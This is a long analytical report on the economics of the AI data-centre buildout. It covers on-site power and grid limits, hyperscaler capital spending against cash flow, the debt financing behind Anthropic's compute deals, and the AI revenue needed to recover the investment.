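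These spare turbines make the electricity expensive. The IEA puts the cost at $180–220 per megawatt-hour if turbines are available 85% of the time, even with cheap American gas. Large industrial users pay as little as $60 for grid power in states such as Texas and Louisiana. In Europe, where gas costs more, on-site power would cost $190–300, compared with an average industrial price of $150. Nearly all the on-site gas projects are therefore in the United States.

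For an AI company, the higher price can still be worth paying. A one-gigawatt site uses about 7.1 TWh a year, so its electricity would cost $1.3–1.6 billion at $180–220 per megawatt-hour. That is $0.7–1.0 billion more than at the grid price used earlier, and would add about a tenth to the site's total annual cost of $8.5 billion. Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* says an AI data centre can earn as much as $10–12 billion per gigawatt, presumably each year.

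The cost of a delay depends on whether the company has already bought the chips. If they are idle, the company loses most of that $10–12 billion in revenue in a year without power, enough to pay the extra cost of on-site power for about ten years. If it can postpone buying them, it loses only the profit, about $1.5–3.5 billion, which would cover two to four years. On-site power therefore makes most sense as a temporary supply until the grid connection is ready, or when the chips are already on their way.

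The other difficulty is getting equipment. Turbine makers can produce 50–60 GW a year for the whole world, but American customers ordered about 54 GW in 2025. Only about a tenth of that was directly for data centres, so they compete with utilities for the rest. Developers have turned to refurbished turbines, fuel cells and ship engines, and one placed a $1.25 billion order with Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a power generator.

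Forecasts of on-site power differ widely. The IEA expects 15–27 GW of on-site gas capacity at data centres by 2030, and estimates that on-site projects could cover 6–13% of the growth in American data-centre capacity. In *US Grid Constraints*, a SemiAnalysis report, Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) expect on-site power to supply more than half of the data centres added each year by 2028, and suggest a total of over 40 GW by then.

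The IEA's lower figure looks too cautious. Satellite images from February 2026 covered 50 GW of planned on-site plants, and about a quarter of that capacity was complete or had at least started site preparation. Since then, Microsoft has agreed to over 5 GW, according to SemiAnalysis (2026), and Cleanview finds that OpenAI and Anthropic have leased more than 10 GW, though the two counts may overlap. But 40 GW of data centres would need 52–68 GW of generators at the IEA's margins. Developers would have to finish more than all 50 GW in under three years, and about three-quarters of it had not started site preparation in February 2026.

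### Batteries, flexible use and other regions

Batteries are useful to data centres because AI loads change quickly. In one case the IEA describes, part of a data centre went from 6 MW to 30 MW in a quarter of a second, while a typical small gas turbine takes about five minutes to start and reach full output. The IEA expects data centres to have 20–25 GW of battery storage by 2030, up from about 5 GW in 2025. These batteries cannot replace a power station, because they store electricity for hours at most.

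Batteries can also help a data centre draw less power from the grid when other users need the most. This could free a lot of capacity, because engineers build the grid for peaks that last only a few hours a year. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the American grid could serve another 76 GW if data centres partly shut down at peak times, cutting their annual consumption by 0.25%. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a Duke University report that estimates roughly 100 GW, without new power plants or grid upgrades. Both estimates exceed the 57 GW of growth that London Economics calculated by adding up utility forecasts.

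The direct cost would be small. A 0.25% cut is equivalent to switching off completely for 22 hours a year. A site that earns $10–12 billion would lose $25–30 million of revenue, and less if it ran on batteries or backup generators during those hours.

Yet few data centres operate this way. Operators promise customers almost uninterrupted service, and grid rules have generally offered little reward for flexibility. Ostrovsky points out that data centres would already be doing it if it were easy. The national total also overstates what developers can use, since spare capacity in one state is little help to a site in another. The method did get a trial of sorts in early 2026, when, according to Allianz, the US Department of Energy used emergency powers to move data centres onto backup generation during peaks in demand.

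Texas lets power plants connect before all the grid upgrades are ready, on condition that they reduce output when lines are overloaded. This is a large part of why its connection queue moves faster than others. Grid operators could make data centres a similar offer, giving them power sooner if they agree to cut demand at peak times.

Developers can also move to regions where the grid has more spare capacity. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides each region's projected data-centre demand in 2030 by its generating capacity. The ratio approaches 0.5 in Ireland and exceeds 0.25 in Oregon, but stays below 0.10 in Texas, Japan and Australia. But the study covers only six companies and leaves out OpenAI, xAI and the specialist cloud firms, so it probably understates the ratio for Texas.

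So far developers have stayed fairly close to cities. Kauf looked at 21 large AI sites that developers are building in the United States and found only two more than 65 km from a city with 100,000 or more inhabitants. The IEA estimates that grid constraints could delay about 20% of the data-centre capacity planned worldwide by 2030.

### Is power the binding limit?

Gartner says power availability now constrains AI capacity. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. McKinsey's *Powering AI* considers a short-term power shortfall more likely than overbuilding.

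Ostrovsky thinks the United States will "probably" keep up. Electricity costs little compared with chips, so companies that can afford the chips should be able to pay for power, if necessary from their own gas turbines. American power generation has barely grown for decades, but demand has barely grown either, so the slow growth does not show that suppliers are unable to expand. Pandey, Ontiveros and Patel (2025) make a similar case in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, based on what developers are doing. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, had forecast that American AI power demand would rise from about 3 GW in 2023 to over 28 GW in 2026, and they say AI companies are getting round the grid by generating power from gas on site.

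Both sides accept that the grid is slow to add capacity. SemiAnalysis expects so much on-site power because it thinks the grid cannot expand fast enough. The two sides disagree about how much power can be brought online sooner by spending more.

Crosier and colleagues explain why high prices may not bring new power plants quickly. An investor must commit money years in advance without knowing how many of the forecast data centres will open. Each new plant also lowers the market price, including for the investor's existing plants. A company that owns many plants may therefore stop building while demand is still growing.

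Their model of the Texas market finds the price P at which demand equals supply:

I × F₁(P) + X × F₂(P) = S

Here, I is the power ordinary customers would use at today's price, X is the power data centres would use at that price, and S is the available supply. F₁ and F₂ reduce I and X as the price rises. The model starts with 55 GW of ordinary demand, 8 GW of data-centre demand and a wholesale price of $30 per megawatt-hour. If ordinary demand grows 3% a year, data centres add 6 GW a year and nobody builds new supply, the price doubles to about $60 in ten years. Data centres take a growing share of the power because they cut their use less when the price rises.

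Some of the model's assumptions are doubtful. It assumes ordinary customers stop using power altogether when the wholesale price reaches $70, but most households pay fixed rates and hardly notice wholesale prices. In a real shortage, prices would probably rise further, or the operator would have to cut people off. The model also assumes data centres stop buying at $150, which is less than some would pay for on-site gas. The model is more useful for showing why investors hesitate than for predicting the price.

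Recent auctions on America's largest grid, PJM, support the concern about investors. PJM serves 13 states and Washington, D.C., and uses these auctions to pay power plants in advance to be available in a future year. The cost of the auction rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in 2025. PJM's demand forecast for 2028–29 has since risen by about 2 GW, but the July 2026 auction attracted only about 525 MW of new supply for that year. Connection delays are partly to blame. Works in Progress says the 2025 auction would have cost 63% less if PJM had connected just 30% of the renewable projects that had waited five years or more.

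Data-centre companies can make a new power plant less risky for investors by signing long contracts for its output. By the end of 2025 they had agreements covering 45 GW of small nuclear reactors, up from about 25 GW a year earlier. But the IEA does not expect the first of these reactors until around 2030, so these agreements cannot solve the immediate problem.

Power is the binding limit if more power alone would lead to more computing. At many sites it clearly would. Worldwide, the case is weaker because memory for AI chips has sold out. The IEA cites analysts who estimate that memory production can support at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027, or around 30 GW with cooling and other overheads. Gartner expects data-centre capacity to grow by 28 GW in 2026, including conventional computing. The memory and power limits are therefore close, and extra power would add little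 to the world total until memory makers expand. That could change later in the decade if compute sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year.

The cost to other customers depends on how much spare capacity a region has. Where there is plenty, data centres spread the grid's fixed costs over more sales. A Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study found that states with growing demand tended to have lower average retail prices. Where capacity is tight, new demand requires new plants and lines. PJM's independent market monitor attributed 40% of the cost of PJM's December 2025 auction to data centres that had not yet opened.

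### Small in the world, larger in the United States

In 2024 data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity, and the IEA expects them to account for less than 10% of the growth in demand to 2030, with industry, electric vehicles and air conditioning each contributing more. In the United States, data centres' consumption rose from 76 TWh in 2018, or 1.9% of the total, to more than 200 TWh in 2025, or 4.8%. The IEA expects data centres to account for almost half of the growth in American demand to 2030.

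A small user can account for much of the growth if it is growing quickly and everyone else is not. Over a single year,

share of growth = share of total demand × own growth rate ÷ growth rate of total demand

Data centres use about 1.5% of the world's electricity. Their consumption grew 17% in 2025 while total demand grew 3%, so they accounted for about 8.5% of the increase (1.5% × 17 ÷ 3). In the United States, where their share is 4.8%, the IEA's forecast implies that their consumption will grow about 15% a year. If total demand grows 2% a year, they would account for 36% of the growth in the first year, and more in later years as their share rises.

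| Place | Extra data-centre demand, 2024–2030 | Increase | Share of all demand growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 530 TWh | 128% | under 10% |
| United States | 240 TWh | 130% | almost half |
| China | 175 TWh | 170% | among the three largest contributors |
| Japan | 15 TWh | 80% | more than half |

Japan's data centres will add only a sixteenth as much demand as America's, yet they make up a larger share of national demand growth because other Japanese demand is hardly growing. The share of growth shows who is driving new investment, but it can mislead about how difficult that investment is. Comparing the added load with the size of the grid and how fast it has grown before is a better way to judge the difficulty.

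### Texas and the post-war boom

In 2025 the operator of the main Texas grid forecast 33 GW of new demand from AI data centres and cryptocurrency mining by 2031. That is 36% of the grid's record peak, which Crosier and colleagues put at 91 GW. Over six years it averages 5.5 GW a year, nearly as much as the whole United States completed in 2025. The operator has since projected that total peak demand could reach 175 GW by 2032. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026) reports a forecast that the state's annual electricity consumption will more than double between 2025 and 2035, an increase of over twice what California uses.

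American electricity use last grew by 5% a year or more between the 1950s and the 1970s, when households were buying air conditioners, refrigerators and washing machines. At that rate, demand doubles about every 14 years. Electricity use was almost flat from 2005 to 2023, so national growth of about 2% a year would be a big change for today's utilities, but it would be less than half the earlier rate.

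Texas is different because the 33 GW from data centres and cryptocurrency mining would by itself raise peak demand by about 5% a year, as fast as the whole country grew during the post-war boom. A peak of 175 GW by 2032 would require growth of more than 11% a year. Many connection requests are speculative, so not all of this growth will happen. But even half of the 33 GW would add 18% to the record peak in six years, and the state's grid operator already expects to be short of power in the summer of 2028.

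The load looks smaller when compared with household appliances. Air conditioning uses 12% of American electricity and lighting 8%, according to Ostrovsky. If the IEA is right, data centres will use about 9% by 2030, somewhat more than lighting does now. The country has served loads of that size for decades.

Data centres are difficult for the grid because so much of their load arrives at once and in one place. Millions of households buy air conditioners and electric cars over many years, so utilities have time to see the demand coming and strengthen the network. One AI campus can add a gigawatt to a single part of the grid within two years. However, a data centre uses power day and night, so it makes better use of the plants and lines that serve it than air conditioners do, especially if it can cut back on hot afternoons. Air conditioners all run hardest on those afternoons, and the plants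 needed to meet that peak sit idle for much of the year.

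## Can the buildout be paid for?

The largest technology companies can still raise the money for the buildout, but since mid-2026 their capital spending has exceeded the cash their businesses bring in. They borrow part of the difference, and many lenders became more cautious in the autumn. Customers' spending on AI must eventually repay the investment, and to do so it would have to grow to several times its current level.

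### Spending and forecasts

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% in a year, by Fitzgerald's count. Their guidance for all of 2026 adds up to $720–740 billion, up from about $640 billion in January. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars together that year.

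The market research firm TrendForce follows nine companies: those four, Oracle, and the Chinese firms ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. In October it forecast that their capital spending would reach $957 billion in 2026, up 106%, and over $1.5 trillion in 2027 (EconoTimes, *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion*, 2026). It had already raised its 2026 forecast from $830 billion in May (TrendForce, *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx*, 2026) to $887 billion in early August (Evertiq, *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026*, 2026). Wall Street analysts' average forecast for AI capex in 2026 also rose, from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to figures compiled by Reuters (The Next Web, 2026).

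Part of the latest increase in forecast spending will buy no extra computing. In October TrendForce raised its forecast for spending growth in 2027 from 50% to 60%, which adds about $96 billion. It mainly cited more expensive complete servers, shortages that are raising component prices, and suppliers that want customers to pay in advance. Advance payments only bring spending forward, so they will make growth in later years look slower.

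TrendForce's server forecast shows the same effect. It expects companies to buy 36% more AI servers in 2027 but spend over 90% more on them, or about 40% more per server. Some of that increase is due to buyers moving to more powerful racks, and some is inflation. TrendForce expected the contract price of server DRAM, the ordinary memory in servers, to rise by about 270% in 2026.

Memory's share of the spending is less certain. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) puts memory at 47% of the cloud companies' capex in 2026 and 68% in 2027. The 2027 figure looks too high, because memory can hardly cost more than the servers that contain it, and Google says servers and networking equipment together made up about 65% of its technical infrastructure spending in the third quarter of 2026. TrendForce gave a more modest figure for Microsoft in May, attributing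 about $25 billion of the company's $190 billion spending outlook, or 13%, to higher component prices.

Higher prices reduce how much compute a given amount of spending buys. If a dollar buys 45% more compute each year, as it did on average from 2023 to 2025, a 60% rise in spending over a year buys 2.3 times as much compute as the year before. If more expensive memory cuts that yearly gain to 20%, the same increase in spending buys only 1.9 times as much.

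### Capital spending has overtaken cash flow

Operating cash flow is the cash a business generates before it invests. Subtracting capex leaves free cash flow, which a company can use to pay dividends, buy back shares or repay debt. In June 2026 Epoch AI compared capex with operating cash flow at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Oracle, fitting exponential trends to their accounts from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Capex was growing 70% a year and operating cash flow 23%. If those trends continued, capex would exceed operating cash flow in about the third quarter of 2026. Starting the cash-flow trend at a different date could move the crossing to the second or fourth quarter.

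The projection was right for the five companies combined. Ehsan (2026), in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In*, reports that their capex was $556.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, while their operating cash flow was $542.9 billion. Capex had never exceeded operating cash flow before in data going back to 2011. A year earlier, operating cash flow exceeded capex by $143.5 billion.

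The table combines Fitzgerald's capex figures with free cash flow from Yicai's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026). The capex column includes finance leases, long-term rentals that accountants treat much like purchases. Free cash flow excludes them because a company pays little cash when it signs one.

| Company | Capex, third quarter of 2026 | Guidance for 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
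| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $170 billion | +$18.6 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |
| Total | $210.2 billion | $720–740 billion | −$26.1 billion |

These four were $26 billion short in the third quarter alone, while all five were only $14 billion short over nine months. They must still have had a surplus in the first half, so the shift from surplus to shortfall came on schedule or at most a quarter early.

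Epoch AI's dates for individual companies were less accurate. Its trends implied that free cash flow would turn negative at Alphabet in early 2027 and at Meta in the third quarter of that year. It actually turned negative at Alphabet in the second quarter of 2026 and at Meta in the third. Besides spending on data centres, Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European Union fine and bought inventory for its sales of TPU systems, which also reduced its free cash flow.

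Spending and cash flow both grew faster than Epoch AI's trends. Ehsan's figures imply that the five companies' capex doubled in a year and their operating cash flow rose by about 29%. The new data centres probably generated some of the extra cash. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bad News for NVIDIA, Amazon, and Microsoft* (2026) pointed out that the projection left out this effect. In the third quarter, revenue grew 39% at Amazon's cloud business, 48% at Microsoft's Azure and 103% at Google Cloud. Their combined revenue was about $110 billion, about $39 billion more than a year earlier.

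A company can have negative free cash flow and still be profitable. If it buys $60 billion of servers and expects them to last six years, it pays the $60 billion at once but subtracts only $10 billion a year from its profits. When Epoch AI made its projection, all five companies were increasingly profitable.

The shortfall could still grow quickly. If capex grows 60% a year and operating cash flow grows 29%, the five companies would be about $230 billion short in 2027 and $670 billion short in 2028. This assumes that both are $750 billion in 2026, close to their current annual rates. The rating agency S&P Global expects free cash flow to stay negative in 2027 and recover by 2029, according to Yicai. For that to happen, capex would have to start growing more slowly than cash flow fairly soon.

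So far the companies have found the money without much trouble. They cut share buybacks by 83%, from $81.8 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $13.6 billion a year later. The five largest hyperscalers also issued nearly $200 billion of debt in the first half of 2026, compared with $136 billion in all of 2025, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). Alphabet has raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. That is only about 2.5% of its market value. Meta still has over $82 billion in cash and securities, according to Phillips's *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (2026).

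### Who bears the loss if Anthropic stops paying?

AI developers don't have decades of profits to draw on, so their suppliers help them borrow. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a buildout that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year.

The larger part pays for chips. Investors led by funds that Apollo manages committed $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems. The borrower is AI XPV Platform, a company created for this deal, which buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders, who hand over the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so that the equipment they could seize after a default grows along with the debt.

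If Anthropic repays the whole sum in equal instalments over five years at about 6% interest, its rent will be roughly $8 billion a year. That was nearly all of its annual revenue at the end of 2025, but about 17% of the $47 billion annual rate it had passed by May 2026. The lenders were relying on Anthropic's revenue to grow, and within months that growth made their loans look much safer.

The debt has three parts, or tranches, which carry different risks.

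| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's guarantee | Repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | yes | before B |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | yes | before B |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | no | last |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. The proceeds go first to the A1 and A2 lenders, and Broadcom covers any shortfall they face, reportedly up to $29 billion. If Anthropic defaulted with the full $34.5 billion outstanding and the racks sold for $15 billion, the A1 and A2 lenders would get $15 billion from the sale and $15 billion from Broadcom. The B lenders would lose everything. Broadcom therefore bears most of the risk, in return for selling more chips.

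The B lenders charge 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders, partly because they have no guarantee and partly because they are repaid last. Epoch AI therefore treats 2.75 points as the most the guarantee could be worth. At that rate, the guarantee would save at most $660 million a year in interest on the $24 billion A2 tranche.

The gap also gives a rough idea of how risky lenders think Anthropic is. If the B lenders expected to lose everything in a default and wanted the same average return as the A2 lenders, an 8.5% rate would cover a default risk of about 2.5% a year, or 12% over five years. Their estimate of that risk would be lower if they wanted extra return for taking risk, and higher if they expected to recover something from the racks. Lenders evidently did not expect Anthropic to fail, but they provided only 13% of the money without a guarantee.

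Anthropic also needs buildings. Five project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres with 1.43 GW of IT power. The loans come to about $10.6 billion per gigawatt, which is most of the $12 billion per gigawatt that buildings, land and utility works typically cost. Fluidstack, a cloud company, rents the data centres and supplies the capacity to Anthropic. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google covers part of the lenders' loss.

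Google's support still leaves lenders with some risk. At Lake Mariner, one of the five sites, it begins only when Fluidstack's lease does. Until then, lenders rely on the developer, TeraWulf, to finish the buildings. They charge 7.75% interest, which Epoch AI thinks reflects possible construction delays and the limits on Google's support. Fluidstack's lease there initially lasts ten years, but Anthropic's lease on the TPUs lasts five, so someone will probably have to pay for new chips halfway through.

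Epoch AI concluded in August 2026 that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing for frontier developers. If investors were willing to lend this much to Anthropic when it was small, they should lend more as it grows. But the plans are growing too, and Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want the same arrangement to support more than 20 GW of computing through 2028. At close to the first deal's price per gigawatt, the chips for 20 GW would cost nearly $700 billion.

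### The autumn of 2026

Share prices fell sharply a few months later. On October 29, Alphabet lost almost 13%, or $500 billion of market value, in the worst day in its history (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). On November 5, the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy share index, fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record (The Next Web, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*).

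A falling share price reduces what a company can raise by selling new shares and may make lenders nervous, but it doesn't reduce the company's cash. Alphabet was still worth about $3.5 trillion after its shares fell, so it could raise a great deal by selling a small stake. The shares fell partly for reasons unrelated to data centres, including slower growth in search advertising.

The debt market is a better test, because the buildout increasingly depends on borrowing. Lenders were demanding better terms by early October, according to *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了* (董, 2026). All four high-yield data-centre bonds issued since July had sold at a discount, compared with three of the previous ten. CleanSpark, which is building a data centre for Meta, sold $2.3 billion of bonds at 98.5 cents on the dollar, with interest of 7.875%. The extra yield investors want on hyperscalers' bonds had risen by 0.25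 percentage points in 2026, compared with 0.04 for comparable borrowers. But no developer had withdrawn a major deal.

Later that month, yields on some AI bonds and loans reached double digits, and the cost of insuring the debt of Broadcom, Oracle and SpaceX rose to levels more common for junk-rated companies, according to 金融界's *AI债务融资激增 华尔街信贷市场开始担忧吃不消* (2026). In the same week, the technology giants raised tens of billions of dollars.

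In November QTS, a Blackstone-backed data-centre operator, cut a planned debt sale from about $800 million to $300 million. It chose to borrow less rather than pay a higher interest rate, according to Ad Valorem's *QTS Cuts Its AI Debt Sale By About 60%* (2026), an AI-written summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The Culled Criterion's AI-assisted *Credit Desks Cool on AI Debt After the Ballot Shock* (2026) relays a Reuters report that lenders were tightening terms even where a hyperscaler guarantees repayment. Both accounts are second-hand but fit the earlier evidence.

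Anthropic's loans show how trouble at one company could spread. Broadcom and Google both profit from the TPUs that Anthropic uses, and both have promised to cover losses if the payments stop. If Anthropic's revenue collapsed, they would lose sales and also have to pay lenders. The racks that serve as collateral would sell for less, because a slump that ruined Anthropic would probably leave other companies with spare chips. The guarantee and the collateral would both lose value just when lenders needed them. The rising cost of insuring Broadcom's debt suggests that investors have begun to worry about this.

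Spending commitments are large compared with the revenue that must pay for them. 董 reports that Anthropic's draft stock-market listing documents show over $500 billion of commitments to spend on computing and infrastructure, more than ten times its annualised revenue in May. Alphabet has $924 billion of future purchase commitments. These sums cover several years, but suppliers are already expanding because of such orders.

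In late 2026, more money alone would buy the hyperscalers little extra computing, because memory has sold out and extra spending would mainly raise its price. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October that the company still had "demand that exceeds supply". Epoch AI's conclusion therefore still holds for the hyperscalers and the developers they support.

It is more doubtful that small cloud companies and inexperienced builders can pay for their part of the buildout. 董 describes projects that need to return 12% a year and have borrowing costs approaching that level. The larger companies could also face a limit by 2028 if their capex keeps growing 60% a year and leaves them hundreds of billions of dollars short.

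### How much revenue would recover $1 trillion?

Investors in the buildout will get their money back only if customers pay enough for AI. The revenue needed each year is

revenue = capex × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ) ÷ m

Here r is the cost of capital, meaning the yearly return that lenders and shareholders require, and n is the number of years the assets earn money. The margin, m, is the share of revenue left after running costs such as electricity and staff, but before the cost of the assets. Without m, this is the formula banks use to set a fixed mortgage payment.

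If $1 trillion of capex, slightly more than TrendForce's nine companies will spend in 2026, were split as Google has recently split its own, $650 billion would go to servers and networking equipment and $350 billion to data centres. Google generally expects the equipment to last six years and the data centres 7 to 40; this estimate assumes 20 years for the data centres. To recover this spending at a 10% cost of capital, the equipment must earn $149 billion a year and the data centres $41 billion, for a total of $190 billion. At a 60% margin, that requires revenue of about $315 billion a year.

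The margin is the least certain of these assumptions. Operating margins were 36% at Google Cloud in the third quarter and 39% at Amazon's cloud business. Both figures are after depreciation, the yearly charge for equipment losing value, so 60% before depreciation is plausible for a cloud company. AI developers must also pay researchers and sales staff out of what customers spend, so 40% may be more realistic for the whole industry.

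| Lifetime of servers | Revenue needed at a 60% margin | Revenue needed at a 40% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $315 billion a year | $475 billion a year |
| 5 years | $355 billion a year | $530 billion a year |
| 4 years | $410 billion a year | $615 billion a year |
| 3 years | $505 billion a year | $755 billion a year |

Halving the servers' lifetime raises the revenue needed by almost 60%. Doubling the cost of capital from 6% to 12% raises the revenue needed by only about a quarter, from $270 billion to $340 billion, assuming servers that last six years and a 60% margin.

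A chip that still works can stop being worth the power and space it uses. If compute per watt improves 40% a year, a new chip does 2.7 times as much work per watt as a three-year-old one and 7.5 times as much as a six-year-old one. An operator short of power will want to replace old chips early, but one with power to spare can keep renting them out while chips are scarce.

Old chips may also earn less each year as better ones arrive. The table assumes steady revenue. If the servers' revenue fell 20% a year, first-year revenue would have to be about $450 billion instead of $315 billion, even with a six-year lifetime.

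Current AI revenue is well below these figures. OpenAI's was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). Adding Anthropic's $47 billion in May gives roughly $100 billion. The true total is probably higher, because Anthropic's figure is six months old and OpenAI's leaves out part of its sales through partners.

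The cloud companies' AI revenue is harder to add up. Microsoft's AI business was running at $37 billion a year by June, according to 24/7 Wall St., but some of that is rent from OpenAI, which has already been counted. Meta earns its return on AI mainly through more effective advertising and doesn't report that revenue separately. The three largest cloud businesses together take in about $157 billion a year more than a year ago, but some of that growth is unrelated to AI, and some comes from AI developers spending investors' money. A fair guess for all AI revenue is $100–200 billion a year.

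That leaves a gap similar to one that David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia described earlier. Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* reports that Cahn calculated the industry needed $600 billion of yearly revenue to justify its infrastructure spending, when it earned about $50–100 billion. Both revenue and the amount to recover have grown since then.

TrendForce's figures imply capex of about $2.95 trillion for 2025 to 2027. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* (2025) attributes about 75% of hyperscaler spending to AI, and at that share AI capex would be about $2.2 trillion. Recovering that would take about $700 billion a year in AI revenue by 2028, assuming that servers last six years and the margin is 60%. AI revenue would have to grow 3.5-fold to 7-fold in two years, which means multiplying by 1.9 to 2.6 each year.

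Recent revenue growth has been fast enough to pay for the buildout if it continues. OpenAI's quarterly revenue nearly tripled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, to $10 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Anthropic's annualised revenue rose fivefold between the end of 2025 and May 2026. But OpenAI's annualised revenue barely changed in October and November. If servers last only three years, the revenue needed in 2028 rises to about $1.1 trillion, and AI revenue would have to grow 2.4-fold to 3.3-fold each year to reach it.

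## Is the spending large beside the economy and earlier investment booms?

Epoch AI estimates that AI investment located in the United States equalled about 0.8% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026. It also expected worldwide AI capital expenditure to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, which is almost 1% of world output, or 3% of US GDP. The two shares of US GDP can both be right because the 3% includes spending outside the United States and the 0.8% does not.

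Companies spend part of the $1 trillion abroad, and that part is not in US GDP, so the 3% is not really a share of GDP. It gives a sense of scale, but it is the wrong figure for judging how much of the American economy goes into building data centres.

### Which figure describes the United States?

Official statistics don't report AI spending separately, so any national figure is an estimate. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) adds up spending on computers, data-centre construction and networking equipment. For computers, Juniewicz extends the 2015–2022 trend in their share of GDP forward and attributes all spending above it to AI. The construction figure comes from the Census Bureau. For networking, Juniewicz uses the sales and market share of one switch maker, Arista, to estimate that data centres worldwide were buying about $36 billion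 of Ethernet switches a year in late 2025. Juniewicz then assigns 70% of that to the United States and adds an estimate for Nvidia's InfiniBand switches.

The networking estimate involves the most guesswork but matters least, since 70% of $36 billion is less than 0.1% of GDP. The trend line for computers matters much more. The method undercounts AI spending if companies have put off buying office computers to pay for AI, and overcounts it if they have bought more office computers than the trend predicts. Spending on computers has closely tracked GPU imports and Nvidia's American sales since mid-2023, which suggests that AI explains most of the rise. But three Federal Reserve economists, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), warn in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* that such estimates may become less reliable as the years before 2023 recede. The method also uses current prices, so higher memory prices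 raise AI's share without adding any computing.

Juniewicz puts AI spending at about 0.8% of GDP and spending on all computing infrastructure at about 1.5%, up from an average of 0.7% before the boom. Epoch AI's summary of this work on its website gives 1.4% and describes it as spending on "AI data centers, hardware, and networking". The 1.4% must include ordinary computing, so anyone who quotes it as AI's share nearly doubles Juniewicz's estimate.

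Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, also estimate 0.8% for the United States, and over 1% for Australia (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, *AI and the global economy*, 2026). The match with Epoch AI is partly luck, because the BIS figure includes factories that make chips and other IT equipment. The BIS figure also appears to rest on a rule of thumb that a data centre's equipment costs three times as much as its construction, which comes from an earlier BIS paper (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, *Financing the AI boom*, 2026).

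Company accounts suggest that 0.8% is too low. Klein (2026), in *The Growth Impulse from the Data Center Boom*, puts the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle at about $150 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or 2% of US GDP. If 72% of that spending was in the United States, matching the US share of the world's AI compute, and three-quarters was for AI, these five companies alone invested about 1.1% of GDP in AI in the United States. Other companies build American data centres too. Klein suspects that the official numbers miss some of the spending. One possible reason is that statisticians class some GPU servers as parts that a business uses up instead of as investment.

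The research firm TS Lombard gives a higher figure, forecasting that the United States will account for more than 80% of $800 billion in worldwide AI spending in 2026 (Roeloffs, 2026, *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says*). A fair range for AI investment within the country in 2026 is therefore 1–2% of GDP.

Measures that include software are much higher. The economics newsletter Apricitas (2026) puts data centres, computers and software together at about 3.5% of GDP. But software makes up roughly 70% of that, and companies were already spending heavily on software before the AI boom.

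| Figure | Spending counted | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | AI infrastructure in the US, first quarter of 2026 | US GDP |
| 1.4–1.5% | all computing infrastructure in the US, same quarter | US GDP |
| about 2% | five companies' worldwide capex, same quarter | US GDP |
| about 2% | AI infrastructure in the US, forecast for 2026 | US GDP |
| almost 1% | worldwide AI capex, 2026 | world output |
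| 3% | worldwide AI capex, 2026 | US GDP |
| 3.5% | data centres, computers and all software in the US | US GDP |

### Why 1% of the economy can supply most of its growth

A category's contribution to growth depends on how fast it is growing as well as on its size:

contribution to growth ≈ share of GDP in the previous period × real growth of the category

If AI investment is 1% of GDP and rises 60% in a year, adjusted for inflation, it adds 0.6 percentage points to GDP growth. If it then stays at that new level, it adds nothing to growth the following year, even though it is still 60% higher than before the rise.

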